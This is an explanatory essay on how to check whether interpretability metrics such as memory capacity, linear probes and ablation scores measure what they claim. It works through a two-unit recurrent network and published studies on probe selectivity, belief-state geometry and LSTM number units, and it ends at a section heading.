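# How to check that an interpretability metric measures something real: from small recurrent networks to large models

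## What an activation metric is and what could show that it works

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a trained machine-learning model. The models are neural networks, which are made of many simple units called neurons. Each neuron combines the numbers it receives and outputs a new number, called its activation. Researchers can record every activation exactly, but it is hard to work out what the recordings mean. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes studies from the mid-2010s in which researchers examined the neurons of text-processing networks by hand and found some whose activations tracked quotation marks, line length or brackets.

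An activation metric is a rule, used in place of visual inspection, that turns a network's activations into a score. The score is meant to measure some property of the network, such as how much of the past it retains or whether it represents a given concept. But the rule also returns a score, sometimes a high one, for a network that lacks the property. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats validation as a separate step, after a researcher has taken a network apart and formed hypotheses about what the parts do.

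### Activations in recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time. It carries a vector of activations, its hidden state, from each time step to the next. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024), Huang, Singh and colleagues use the common form of the update:

h_t = f(W_h h_(t−1) + W_x x_t + b)

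Here x_t is the input at step t and h_t is the hidden state after that input. The matrix W_h holds the weights from the old hidden state to the new one, W_x holds the weights from the input, and b is the bias, a vector of constants. The function f acts on each unit separately; Huang and colleagues use the hyperbolic tangent, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. A readout, usually one more matrix of weights, turns the hidden state into the output. The weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them until the outputs are close to the right answers.

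An activation metric for such a network is a function of the hidden states, often together with the inputs. Memory capacity, which dates from 2002, is a well-studied example. Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2023), in *Memory of recurrent networks*, define it one lag at a time. For a lag of τ steps, find the weighted sum of hidden units that comes closest to the input of τ steps ago, and record the share of that input's variance that the sum recovers:

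MC_τ = 1 − min_w E[(x_(t−τ) − w·h_t)²] / Var(x_t)

The total memory capacity is the sum of MC_τ over all lags, starting from zero. A lag contributes 1 if a linear readout of the hidden state can perfectly reconstruct the input from that many steps earlier, and 0 if it can reconstruct none of it. The formula does not include the network's output.

Most large language models are transformers, which, unlike recurrent networks, have no hidden state that passes from one time step to the next. A transformer takes in a whole sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Attention moves information between positions by taking weighted mixtures of their vectors. Barez and colleagues describe a simple case in which one attention component writes information about each token into the next position's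 residual stream, and a component in a later layer reads it there to continue a repeated pattern. Metrics for transformers typically use the residual stream at some layer and position where metrics for recurrent networks use h_t. Probes, small models that researchers train to predict a chosen variable from activations, also typically use the residual stream in transformers. *What do your logits know?* (2026) points out that such probes measure whether information is available there, but not whether the model makes causal use of it.

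### Three claims behind one score

Someone who reports a high score on a "memory" metric may mean that the activations contain information about past inputs, so that a person with only the activations could work out what the inputs were. Or they may mean that the network uses this information, so that removing it would change the output. By using the word "memory", they also claim that the metric measures memory rather than something that correlates with it, such as the size of the activations. These three claims need different evidence.

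Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish between information being present in a network and the network using it. They add that evidence that a component matters to the output doesn't establish what the component does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists four basic ways a finding can fail, one of which is a mismatch between what was measured and what was claimed. In its example, a researcher shows that a concept can be decoded from activations but reports that the network computes the concept. This kind of mistake seems to be common. *Position* (2026) audited small samples of papers on the mechanisms inside networks and repeatedly found a validation score used in place of the assumptions that a causal claim would need.

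### A memory network with two units

A network small enough to work through by hand shows how far the claims can come apart. At each step it receives −1, 0 or +1, and its task is to output the last nonzero input. (Huang and colleagues train networks on a version with several channels, the flip-flop task.) The network has two units, both starting at 0:

a_t = clip(a_(t−1) + 2x_t, −1, 1)

b_t = 0.5 b_(t−1) + x_t

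The clip lowers values above 1 to 1 and raises values below −1 to −1. In the general update equation, W_h has 1 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and W_x has entries 2 and 1. The biases are zero, so from here on b refers only to the unit. The function f applies the clip to unit a and leaves unit b unchanged. The readout copies a and gives b a weight of zero.

| Step | Input | Correct answer | Unit a | Unit b |
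|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | +1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.75 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.375 |
| 5 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.1875 |

Unit a holds the answer. Unit b shrinks over runs of 0s, but in exact arithmetic its sign is correct at every step of every sequence once a nonzero input has arrived. Each step halves b and then adds the input, which is +1, −1 or 0, so |b| stays below 2 and 0.5|b| stays below 1. A new input of +1 or −1 is therefore larger in size than the halved b, and b takes the sign of the input. An input of 0 halves b without changing its sign. b can come close to 0 after a nonzero input; for example, ten inputs of +1 followed by one of −1 leave it at about −0.001.

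We can score a unit's memory by the share of steps on which its sign matches the correct answer. Both units score 100%. But setting b to zero at every step does not change the output on any sequence, because the readout ignores b and no connection leads from b to a. Setting a to zero makes the output 0 from then on.

Memory capacity is no better at distinguishing the memory the network uses from the one it doesn't use. If the inputs are random, independent and zero on average, unit b alone explains 75% of the variance of the current input, 18.75% of the one before, about 4.7% of the one before that, and so on. These shares add up to 1, the maximum for a single linear unit. The total would also be 1 if the factor were any other number between −1 and 1 instead of 0.5.

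*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an earlier example of idle units of this kind. Its appendix constructs a network that adds three numbers, i, j and k. One hidden unit equals i + j exactly and another equals k, but both have an output weight of zero, and the output comes entirely from a third unit. A probe would read i + j perfectly from the first unit, even though that unit has no effect on the output.

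Trained networks show the same gap between what a probe can read and what the network uses, though less starkly. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from the internal vectors of BERT, a transformer language model, and measured the damage to its word predictions. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much removing it damaged the predictions. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a network that solves Sudoku and maze puzzles with two internal states. Probes could read many task variables from both states, but removing the directions the probes relied on did about as much harm as removing random ones. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in transformers that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately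 from the vectors for the objects, but overwriting those vectors no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, overwriting them changed the answer even though probes recovered little of the count.

### Five checks

The most direct way to check a metric is to apply it where the true value is known independently. The two-unit network has two kinds of ground truth: the correct answer at each step and the wiring. The sign score passes the check against the correct answers for both units, but it fails the check against the wiring. A measure of the memory that the network uses should give unit b zero, and the sign score gives it 100%. This one comparison is enough to reject the score as a measure of use.

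Memory capacity also has a ground truth. For linear recurrent networks with randomly drawn weights, mathematicians have proved that the total capacity almost surely equals the number of units. Ballarin and colleagues observe that many published simulations contradict this theorem, and they trace the discrepancy to numerical errors in the standard ways of computing the metric, which can make the estimate too high or too low. Researchers had drawn design advice from these errors, such as that sparse connections maximise memory, even though the capacity was already at its maximum. The metric's formula was correct, and without the theorem it would have been hard to tell that the computed values were wrong. However, a test against ground truth can't show that a metric works on networks unlike those tested.

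Ablation tests whether a network uses part of its activations. Researchers remove or overwrite that part and measure how the output changes. Barez and colleagues use the result to calculate a necessity score, which is one minus the ratio of performance after the ablation to performance before it. Unit a has a necessity of 1 and unit b has a necessity of 0. Barez and colleagues also recommend ablating random components of the same size for comparison, since almost any damage may lower performance somewhat.

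Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, ran such a comparison on two-layer transformers that complete sequences of nested brackets. The correct closing bracket depends on the most recent bracket still open. Probes could decode the nesting depth, but removing the directions that encoded it did not lower accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking attention to the most recent open bracket lowered accuracy on long-distance pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, while blocking a random attention link lowered it by 0.014.

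An ablation without effect doesn't prove that the network ignores the ablated part, because another part may do the same job. If the readout of the two-unit network is changed to output the sign of a + b, the network reads both units, yet every answer stays right when either one is deleted. It fails only when both are deleted. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through a similar case with two copies of an input, either of which suffices. In large networks, later components can also partly make up for a missing one. Sharma and colleagues qualified their own result after further interventions showed that the depth and distance directions do help compute where attention goes, so calling them "decodable but unused" would be too strong.

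An ablation that does have an effect is also ambiguous. In a neuroscience example from Hu and colleagues, silencing one song region in a zebra finch's brain stops the song at once, but the bird recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had disrupted circuits downstream. In artificial networks, the result also depends on whether the researcher replaces the removed activations with zeros, averages or values from another input.

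**A null baseline.** Whatever score a metric gives, it helps to know what it gives where the property is absent. An untrained network of the same architecture is the usual choice, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a statistical test of it. Compute the score on the trained network and on B randomly initialised ones, count the random networks that score at least as high, add 1, and divide by B + 1. The result is a p-value, and 20 random networks are enough to get it below the customary 0.05. (Its title refers to a dead salmon that neuroscientists put in a brain scanner. Standard analyses found brain regions that responded to photographs of people.)

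Unit b does badly here because a unit can leak without being trained. If the recurrent weight of an untrained linear unit is drawn at random between −1 and 1, it falls between 0 and 0.5 one time in four, and the argument about signs then applies unchanged. A negative input weight would reverse the sign consistently, which a probe would correct. With 100 random units, the p-value is about 0.26. Real untrained networks behave much like this. *Scalable Online Recurrent Learning Using Columnar Neural Networks* (2021) examined two common recurrent designs, the LSTM and the GRU, whose gates control how much of the state survives each step. With the usual random weights, the gate that controls forgetting is near 0.5, the same factor as in unit b.

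Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, trained classifiers to identify a nearby word from a single hidden state, and untrained LSTMs beat every trained model. On part-of-speech tagging, the untrained network came within 3 percentage points of the best trained one. Results like these are a strong reason to report a probe's score on the untrained network. Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020), in *Analyzing analytical methods*, discuss earlier studies of how speech networks represent phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, none of which had reported this score. In their own experiments, a classifier applied to single moments of speech scored only slightly differently on the trained and untrained versions of one model.

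A failed null test means only that we can't infer from the score that training created something. It doesn't show what the network uses or that information is missing. Unit a carries the entire output, but it also scores 100%, so it gets the same p-value of 0.26 as unit b. When *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* probed BERT for parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks, but much of the information was already in the vectors for individual words and survived a pass through random layers.

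Another check is whether a finding repeats across seeds. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, and a new seed gives a new network trained in the same way. Networks that perform equally well can differ inside, which is why Huang and colleagues train 50 for each task and stop them all at a comparable error. Another run on the flip-flop task might produce no unit like b, or might split the answer between two units. A finding that appears under only one seed is a fact about one network. Agreement across seeds doesn't rule out an artefact of the architecture, because the artefact would recur under every seed. For example, leaky units need no training, so they can appear under any seed and give an equally high sign score.

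**Comparison with simpler measures.** A rule that reports the current input gets two of the five steps in the table right. Unit b gets all five, so its score reflects something about the past. But the result depends on the inputs. If only one input in ten were zero, copying the current input would be right about 90% of the time, and a "memory" score of 92% would have little to do with memory. Zhang and Bowman used a similar baseline for a fine-grained grammatical tagging task with 1,327 possible tags. Giving each word its most frequent tag was right 71.6% of the time. When they cut the classifiers' training data to 1%, the untrained LSTMs fell below this baseline, which suggests that the classifiers had earlier succeeded by memorising combinations of neighbouring words.

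Such a comparison can show that a metric adds nothing, but not that a metric which adds something measures what it is named after. Unit b is again the counterexample, since it easily beats the copying rule.

### Reliability and validity

The social sciences have long distinguished reliability from validity, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) explains the distinction for computer scientists. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives similar results while the thing measured stays the same. It is valid to the extent that it captures what it is supposed to capture. One of the paper's examples of unreliability is a statistical model of teaching quality that gave an experienced New York teacher 6 points out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Scores that vary this much are also hard to check for validity.

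A reliable metric can still be invalid. The sign score of unit b is 100% on every test set, but it is worthless as a measure of the memory behind the network's answers. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) found the same fault in metrics that grade short descriptions of what a neuron responds to. They made massive changes to the concept labels on which the grading depends, and many commonly used metrics gave the same scores when they should have given different ones.

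Jacobs and Wallach divide validity into several aspects, three of which apply directly to activation metrics. A metric has convergent validity if it agrees with trusted measures of the same property. For example, a measure of used memory should agree with the effect of ablation. A metric has discriminant validity if it does not track properties it isn't meant to measure, such as the share of zeros in the input. It has predictive validity if it predicts something that was not used to compute it, such as how well a network performs when the gaps between nonzero inputs are longer than any in training. Jacobs and Wallach regard validity as a matter of degree, which evidence and argument can raise but never conclusively establish.

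## Reading a known variable out of small recurrent networks

We know how the two-unit memory network works because we chose its weights. A real network's weights come from training, so nobody knows beforehand what its hidden state will hold. But if the task is small and exactly defined, researchers can write down several methods that would solve it, work out which intermediate values each method computes, and look for those values in the hidden state.

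### Nested arithmetic

Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, read a known variable out of networks trained on arithmetic. Each network takes in an expression such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)) one symbol at a time and outputs its value. The vocabulary has 25 symbols: the integers from −10 to 10, plus, minus and the two brackets. Every operation has its own pair of brackets.

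There are at least two ways to evaluate such an expression from left to right. At each opening bracket, the recursive strategy stores the unfinished result and the operator outside the bracket on a stack, then starts calculating from zero. At the closing bracket, it retrieves them and combines them with the result from inside. The cumulative strategy keeps a single running total and immediately adds or subtracts each number. To do this, it has to track the mode, which is whether the next number counts as plus or minus in the whole expression. A minus sign reverses the mode, a plus sign leaves it alone, and a closing bracket restores the mode from before the matching opening bracket.

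| Symbol read | Recursive result | Cumulative result | Cumulative mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 0 | 0 | + |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | + |
| − | 5 | 5 | − |
| ( | 0 | 5 | − |
| ( | 0 | 5 | − |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | − |
| − | 2 | 3 | + |
| 3 | −1 | 6 | + |
| ) | −1 | 6 | − |
| + | −1 | 6 | − |
| 7 | 6 | −1 | − |
| ) | −1 | −1 | − |
| ) | −1 | −1 | + |

After the 3, the recursive result is −1, the value of 2 − 3. The cumulative result is 6, because the two minus signs that apply to the 3 cancel and 5 − 2 + 3 = 6. Both end at −1, so we can't tell from the network's final answers which strategy it follows.

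Hupkes and colleagues trained 20 GRUs, each with 15 hidden units, on expressions containing one, two, four, five or seven numbers. The only training signal was the error in the final answer. Most of the networks also generalized to lengths not seen in training, although their errors grew slowly with length. The researchers then trained linear probes, which they called diagnostic classifiers, to predict the recursive result, the cumulative result and the mode from the best network's hidden state at every step. They kept the probes linear so that the probes would read out values rather than do the arithmetic.

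On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the probes' predictions correlated at 0.95 with the cumulative result and at 0.52 with the recursive one. The probe for the mode was 98 to 100% accurate on expressions with up to five numbers and 93% accurate on those with nine.

The gap between the two correlations is more informative than the 0.95 alone. Both probes had the same form and saw the same hidden states, so a probe that could extract any variable from them should have done well on both targets. But one target may be easier to decode than the other. The recursive result resets to zero at every opening bracket, while the cumulative result is a signed sum of the numbers so far, and an untrained network might retain part of that sum. Hupkes and colleagues did not report the correlations for untrained networks.

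The cumulative probe also does poorly on expressions where it should do well. In a fully left-branching expression such as (((5 − 2) − 3) + 7), both strategies produce the same intermediate results: 5, 3, 0 and 7. The probe did very well on these expressions, but this doesn't favour either strategy. In a fully right-branching expression such as (5 − (2 − (3 + 7))), the strategies diverge from the second number on, and there the probe did poorly. A network that followed the cumulative strategy exactly should do better on right-branching expressions than on left-branching ones, because all the closing brackets come at the end and it never has to restore an earlier mode while numbers are still arriving. The GRUs did much worse on them. The values the probe read out also drifted at every step, whereas the true running total changes only when a number arrives. The probe results support only what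 Hupkes and colleagues concluded, that the network roughly approximates the cumulative strategy.

The probes don't show whether the network uses the running total it holds. The researchers found two units whose activation changed sharply when the mode flipped. The output layer gave one a negative weight and the other a weight near zero. The second unit may still affect the output through its connections to other units, but nobody tested this by overwriting its activation.

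### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe is itself a trained model, so a high score may reflect what it learned from its training labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) note in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation preserves its input completely, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. For example, a language model's vector for a word usually reveals which word it is. A probe trained to tag parts of speech could then memorise that "walk" is a verb, an example from *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), and would score well without finding any grammar in the vectors.

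Hewitt and Liang's remedy is a control task. They gave each word type (a distinct word, as opposed to one of its occurrences) a random tag, drawn so that every tag was about as common as in the real data. They then relabelled the corpus so that all occurrences of a word carried its random tag. Knowing grammar doesn't help with this task. A probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The selectivity of a probe is the difference between its two scores:

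selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested ELMo, a language model whose LSTMs read each sentence in both directions. For comparison, they probed an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's word vectors. There were 45 possible tags. One probe was linear, and the other had a hidden layer of 1,000 units.

| Representation | Linear probe: real / control | Selectivity | Hidden-layer probe: real / control | Selectivity |
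|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 / 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 / 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 / 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 / 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 / 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 / 88.2 | 8.8 |

On ELMo's first layer, the two probes tagged almost equally well. But the probe with the hidden layer also learned 92.8% of the random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, then the most popular way of restraining a probe, did not reliably help. When the task was to find the word on which each word depends grammatically, the hidden-layer probe did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

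Selectivity also changes the comparison with the untrained network. The linear probe on ELMo's second layer beats the one on the untrained LSTM by 10.8 points in selectivity but only 0.3 in accuracy, so accuracy alone might suggest that training added almost nothing. Hewitt and Liang argue that a word's identity is harder to read from the second layer, so a probe that still tags well there must rely on something else.

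Critics have questioned what selectivity measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that real tagging depends on context, while the control task does not. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the best possible solution is pure memorisation. The two tasks therefore differ in more than whether grammar is relevant. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity gave the wrong ranking. A new kind of probe reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the study, although the other tests indicated the opposite. The paper's explanation is that success on random tags does not depend on the probe alone, because vectors that make words easy to tell apart also contribute.

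Researchers also disagree about whether to restrict probes at all. A simple probe can miss information that is present but hard to extract, and *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) distinguishes the amount of information from the ease of extracting it. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how briefly the labels can be encoded given the vectors, which accounts for the probe's effort and does not require tuning the probe for selectivity. High selectivity makes one rival explanation unlikely, namely that the probe memorised word labels. This interpretation is safer than that of Barez and colleagues, who take high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property.

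Memorisation by the probe is unlikely to explain the arithmetic result, because a linear probe on 15 units has only 16 parameters, too few to memorise thousands of expressions. Assigning random labels to the 25 symbols would test only whether the hidden state reveals the latest symbol. A more useful control would pair each hidden state with the running total from a different expression of the same shape.

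### Belief states

For some tasks, theory predicts not only which values a network should hold but also how they should lie relative to one another. A hidden Markov process emits tokens while it moves at random between hidden states. An observer sees only the tokens. The observer's belief state is the list of probabilities of each hidden state, given the tokens so far. If η is the current belief, written as a row, then after a new token x the belief becomes

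η′ = η T^(x) / (η T^(x) 1)

Row i, column j of the matrix T^(x) is the probability that the process, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. The 1 at the end is a column of ones, so the denominator is the total probability of seeing x. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, over and over. An observer who starts with no information gives each of the three phases a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first token is 1. It was either the fixed 1 or a random bit, and the fixed 1 is twice as likely. The observer therefore gives a probability of 2/3 to a random bit coming next and 1/3 to the fixed 0. If the next token is also 1, that second 1 must be the random bit, and the observer knows the phase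 from then on. If it is 0, the token after it is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1.

The next token was also equally likely to be 0 or 1 at the start. The belief at the start and the belief after "1, 0" therefore give the same forecast for the next token, but different forecasts for the token after that. We can use this to test whether a network tracks beliefs, because it would then represent the two situations differently, which a network that holds only its next-token forecast would not do.

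Shai and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next token of two such processes. One, Mess3, has three hidden states, so each belief is a point in a triangle, and the points form a fractal. They fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream to the beliefs, and the map's outputs formed the same fractal.

A linear map from 64 dimensions to a triangle might produce a similar picture from any activations, so they ran several controls. The fractal's detail was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually. A map fitted on 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%. They also shuffled which input belonged to which point of the fractal, much like assigning random labels in a control task. A map fitted to these shuffled pairs sent every activation to the centre of the triangle.

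The second process emits two random bits and then 1 if they differ or 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which share the same forecast for the next token. Distances between beliefs in the network matched the distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect linear relationship), but matched the distances between next-token forecasts with an R² of only 0.31. The network evidently kept distinctions that were not needed to predict the next token. The linear map recovered these beliefs only when it received all the layers together, so a probe on the final layer alone would have missed them.

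These results show that the beliefs are present in the network, but Shai and colleagues state that they did not test whether it calculates them with anything like the update formula. A poor linear fit would not have proved that the beliefs were absent, because someone had already built a transformer by hand that solves the second task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

The theory is firmer for recurrent networks. Shai and colleagues cite a theorem implying that a recurrent network can predict as well as possible only if its hidden state contains everything from the past that matters for the future. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, ran the test on transformers and on LSTMs, GRUs and plain recurrent networks with four layers of 64 units each. Besides Mess3, they used processes that no ordinary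 finite-state hidden Markov model can generate. The mathematics of quantum theory, or a generalisation of it, can still describe beliefs about these processes with a few numbers.

Besides the usual baselines, the researchers tested a rival theory. They approximated each process by a classical model that uses only the last three tokens, and tried to fit that model's beliefs to the same activations. In transformers and LSTMs, the similarities between pairs of beliefs matched the correct theory with an R² of 0.99 to 1.00. For the processes beyond classical models, the rival theory reached only 0.36 to 0.56. Untrained networks also gave a poor fit. The comparison somewhat favored the correct theory, because the rival's beliefs can have up to 64 entries and are harder to fit. Every network used the same seed, so the agreement across architectures rests on one training run per combination of network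 and process.

Such results do not always carry over from one architecture to another. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) trained networks to predict a random walk on a grid that has to end at a given point after 20 steps. The walker's position and the time are all a network needs to predict the rest of the walk as well as possible. Transformers, LSTMs and GRUs all reached the best possible loss. In the transformers, position and time were easy to read immediately after the attention step, and later layers turned them into probabilities for the next step. The recurrent networks showed no such separate stage, so even networks that perform equally well, or perfectly, can hold a variable in different places or forms.

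Knowing the process behind the data does not always reveal what to look for either. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained recurrent networks to generate the output of a hidden Markov model from random noise. Without noise, the activity always settled at a single point, not at a separate point for each hidden state as one might expect. With noise, it followed a closed orbit with slow regions that favoured different outputs. For hidden Markov models whose states form a chain, going from two hidden states to five added no slow regions. The networks produced the finer gradations by changing how the readout was aligned with the orbit. A small group of "kick neurons" triggered the moves between regions, which Torre and colleagues confirmed by intervening on those neurons.

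This is consistent with the belief-state results, because a network that generates tokens from noise doesn't have to infer a hidden state from them, as a network that predicts tokens does. But a researcher who looked for one stable pattern per hidden state in the generating network would have been looking for the wrong thing, even though the process was known exactly.

### Information that outlives its use

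The theory requires an optimal predictor to keep whatever information still helps prediction, but doesn't require it to discard the rest. A forum post, *toy transformers may represent belief state geometry*, adds a "coin" to Shai and colleagues' experiment, a random element that affects the tokens for a while and then becomes irrelevant. Its author expected the transformer to drop the coin once it no longer helped prediction, but the result of the toss could still be read from the residual stream long afterwards.

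Removing the direction that encoded the coin made no difference to the predictions after the coin had become irrelevant, but it sharply raised the loss while the coin still mattered. The second result makes the first convincing because it shows that the ablation does remove the coin. Once irrelevant, the coin is a trained counterpart of the idle unit b in the two-unit network.

Narrowing the residual stream did not by itself make the transformer forget. The post attributes this to attention, which can look back at the earlier tokens and work out the coin again. Some outdated coins did disappear, oldest first, but only when several competed for space in a narrow network. A recurrent network cannot look back, so it might forget sooner. The post suggests testing a model that has to carry its state forward. It gives no loss values, so it is weaker evidence than the published experiments.

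### Variables that nobody has defined exactly

In all these experiments, the researchers could calculate the correct value of the variable for every input, which they usually can't do for a large language model. Shai and colleagues point out that beliefs about natural language would need more dimensions than the residual stream has and would be infeasible to calculate exactly. Any version inside the model would have to be compressed, and there is no theory yet of what information the compression keeps.

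Researchers therefore supply their own labels. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that uses layer 12 of Llama-3-8B to separate true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. The test statements were unambiguous, so there is little doubt about the labels, but it is less clear which variable the probe found. The labels could fit truth, what most people would accept, or what texts commonly assert, and these differ on exactly the statements that the test left out. In the arithmetic task, researchers can write out both strategies and find the step where they disagree, but nobody can yet do that for "truth" in a language model.

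One way around this is to create the variable by an intervention. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) altered a model's activations on some runs but not others, so the researchers knew the right answer for every run. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear probe detected the alteration with 95.8% accuracy on new data, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers refitted the probe 200 times to estimate what it would score by chance. They also excluded any place in the network where the probe did no better than chance, because a model may fail to report an alteration there simply because it left no trace.

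*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) uses a model's behaviour to label whether it relies on a hint in its prompt. The researchers labelled each example by comparing the probability of the hinted answer with and without the hint, using a threshold of 0.1, and trained a probe to predict the label. The label therefore reflects an effect of the hint, although the choice of threshold affects how some examples are labelled.

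Control tasks also need a new form in large models, because the shortcut a probe can exploit is not always word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would recover the answer when copied into another run. Early states worked more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. One control therefore gave all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. The score was the chance that a probe ranked a random successful state above a random failed one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

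Even a well-controlled probe cannot establish whether a model uses the information the probe decodes. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a linear probe told true premises from false ones in Minerva-7B with up to 77% accuracy, but intervening along the probe's direction did not reach the mechanism behind the model's false answers. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compared two models that handle text and images. Probes were at least 99.9% accurate in every layer of both models, but interventions affected the models differently. In Chameleon-7B, intervening on a single direction had the intended effect. In the part of BAGEL that handles understanding, removing one or several directions had no selective effect, apparently because the information was entangled with the model's general abilities.

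## Removing units from an LSTM language model

Researchers can remove each unit of a network in turn, note which removals hurt its performance, and then investigate what those units encode. This reverses the order of probing, where they first find a variable and then test whether the network uses it. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) applies this method to a recurrent network trained to predict the next word of Wikipedia text. The network has two LSTM layers of 650 units each and received no explicit training in grammar.

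### Two units out of 1,300

A present-tense English verb agrees in number with its subject, even when another noun is closer. In "the boys near the car greet the guy", the verb is plural because "boys" is plural, so a network that predicts the verb has to retain the number of "boys" after processing "car". Lakretz and colleagues gave the network the words before the verb in each sentence and compared the probabilities it assigned to the singular and plural verb forms. Accuracy is the share of sentences in which the correct form had the higher probability, so guessing would give 50%.

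They then repeated the tests 1,300 times, each time fixing a different unit's activation at zero. Two units in the second layer, 776 and 988, stood out.

| Start of sentence | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy greets | 100 | – | – |
| the boys greet | 100 | – | – |
| the boy near the car greets | 99.2 | – | – |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
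| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |

The figures are percentages, and a dash marks a fall of less than 10%. Unit 776 mattered only when the subject was plural, and unit 988 only when it was singular. Removing a unit did not always reduce accuracy to chance. When an adverb followed the prepositional phrase ("the boys near the car kindly greet"), removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 63.7%. On a mixed set of sentences from real text, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing unit 988 had no comparable effect, so a researcher who used only that set could have missed unit 988.

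### How the number units work

The sweep shows that the two units matter but not what they do. For that, Lakretz and colleagues recorded the units' gates. Besides its activation h_t, each LSTM unit has a cell state C_t, which stores information between steps:

C_t = f_t C_(t−1) + i_t C̃_t

h_t = o_t tanh(C_t)

Each of the three gates takes a value between 0 and 1. The forget gate f_t sets how much of the old cell state remains, the input gate i_t sets how much of a new candidate value C̃_t enters, and the output gate o_t sets how much the unit passes on. In the example, three words separate "boys" from the verb. A forget gate at 0.5, a typical value before training, would leave one eighth of the signal after them. With the forget gate at 1 and the input gate at 0, the unit would keep the whole signal.

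Both number units came close to this second pattern. The input gate opened at the subject and then closed, the forget gate stayed high until the verb, and the cell state held steady even when the noun in between had the opposite number. The weights from each unit to the output also formed two separate groups, one for singular and one for plural verb forms. The weights from two arbitrary comparison units did not separate this way.

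The number units' gates seem to depend on a third unit, 1150. Its activity rises from the subject to the verb and drops immediately afterwards, even when a relative clause with its own verb comes in between. Its weights push the forget gates of both number units towards 1 and their input gates towards 0. The causal evidence for this role is weaker, because removing unit 1150 alone had no effect comparable to that of removing a number unit. The researchers found a significant effect on most of the difficult sentences only when they removed a whole group of units that track syntax.

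The recordings also explain why the network still handled short sentences after the ablations. A linear model could read the subject's number from the rest of the network for several words, but its prediction flipped when a noun of the opposite number appeared. Ten other units encode the number of the most recent noun, which is enough when that noun is the subject and the verb follows soon after.

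### The same result in twenty Italian networks

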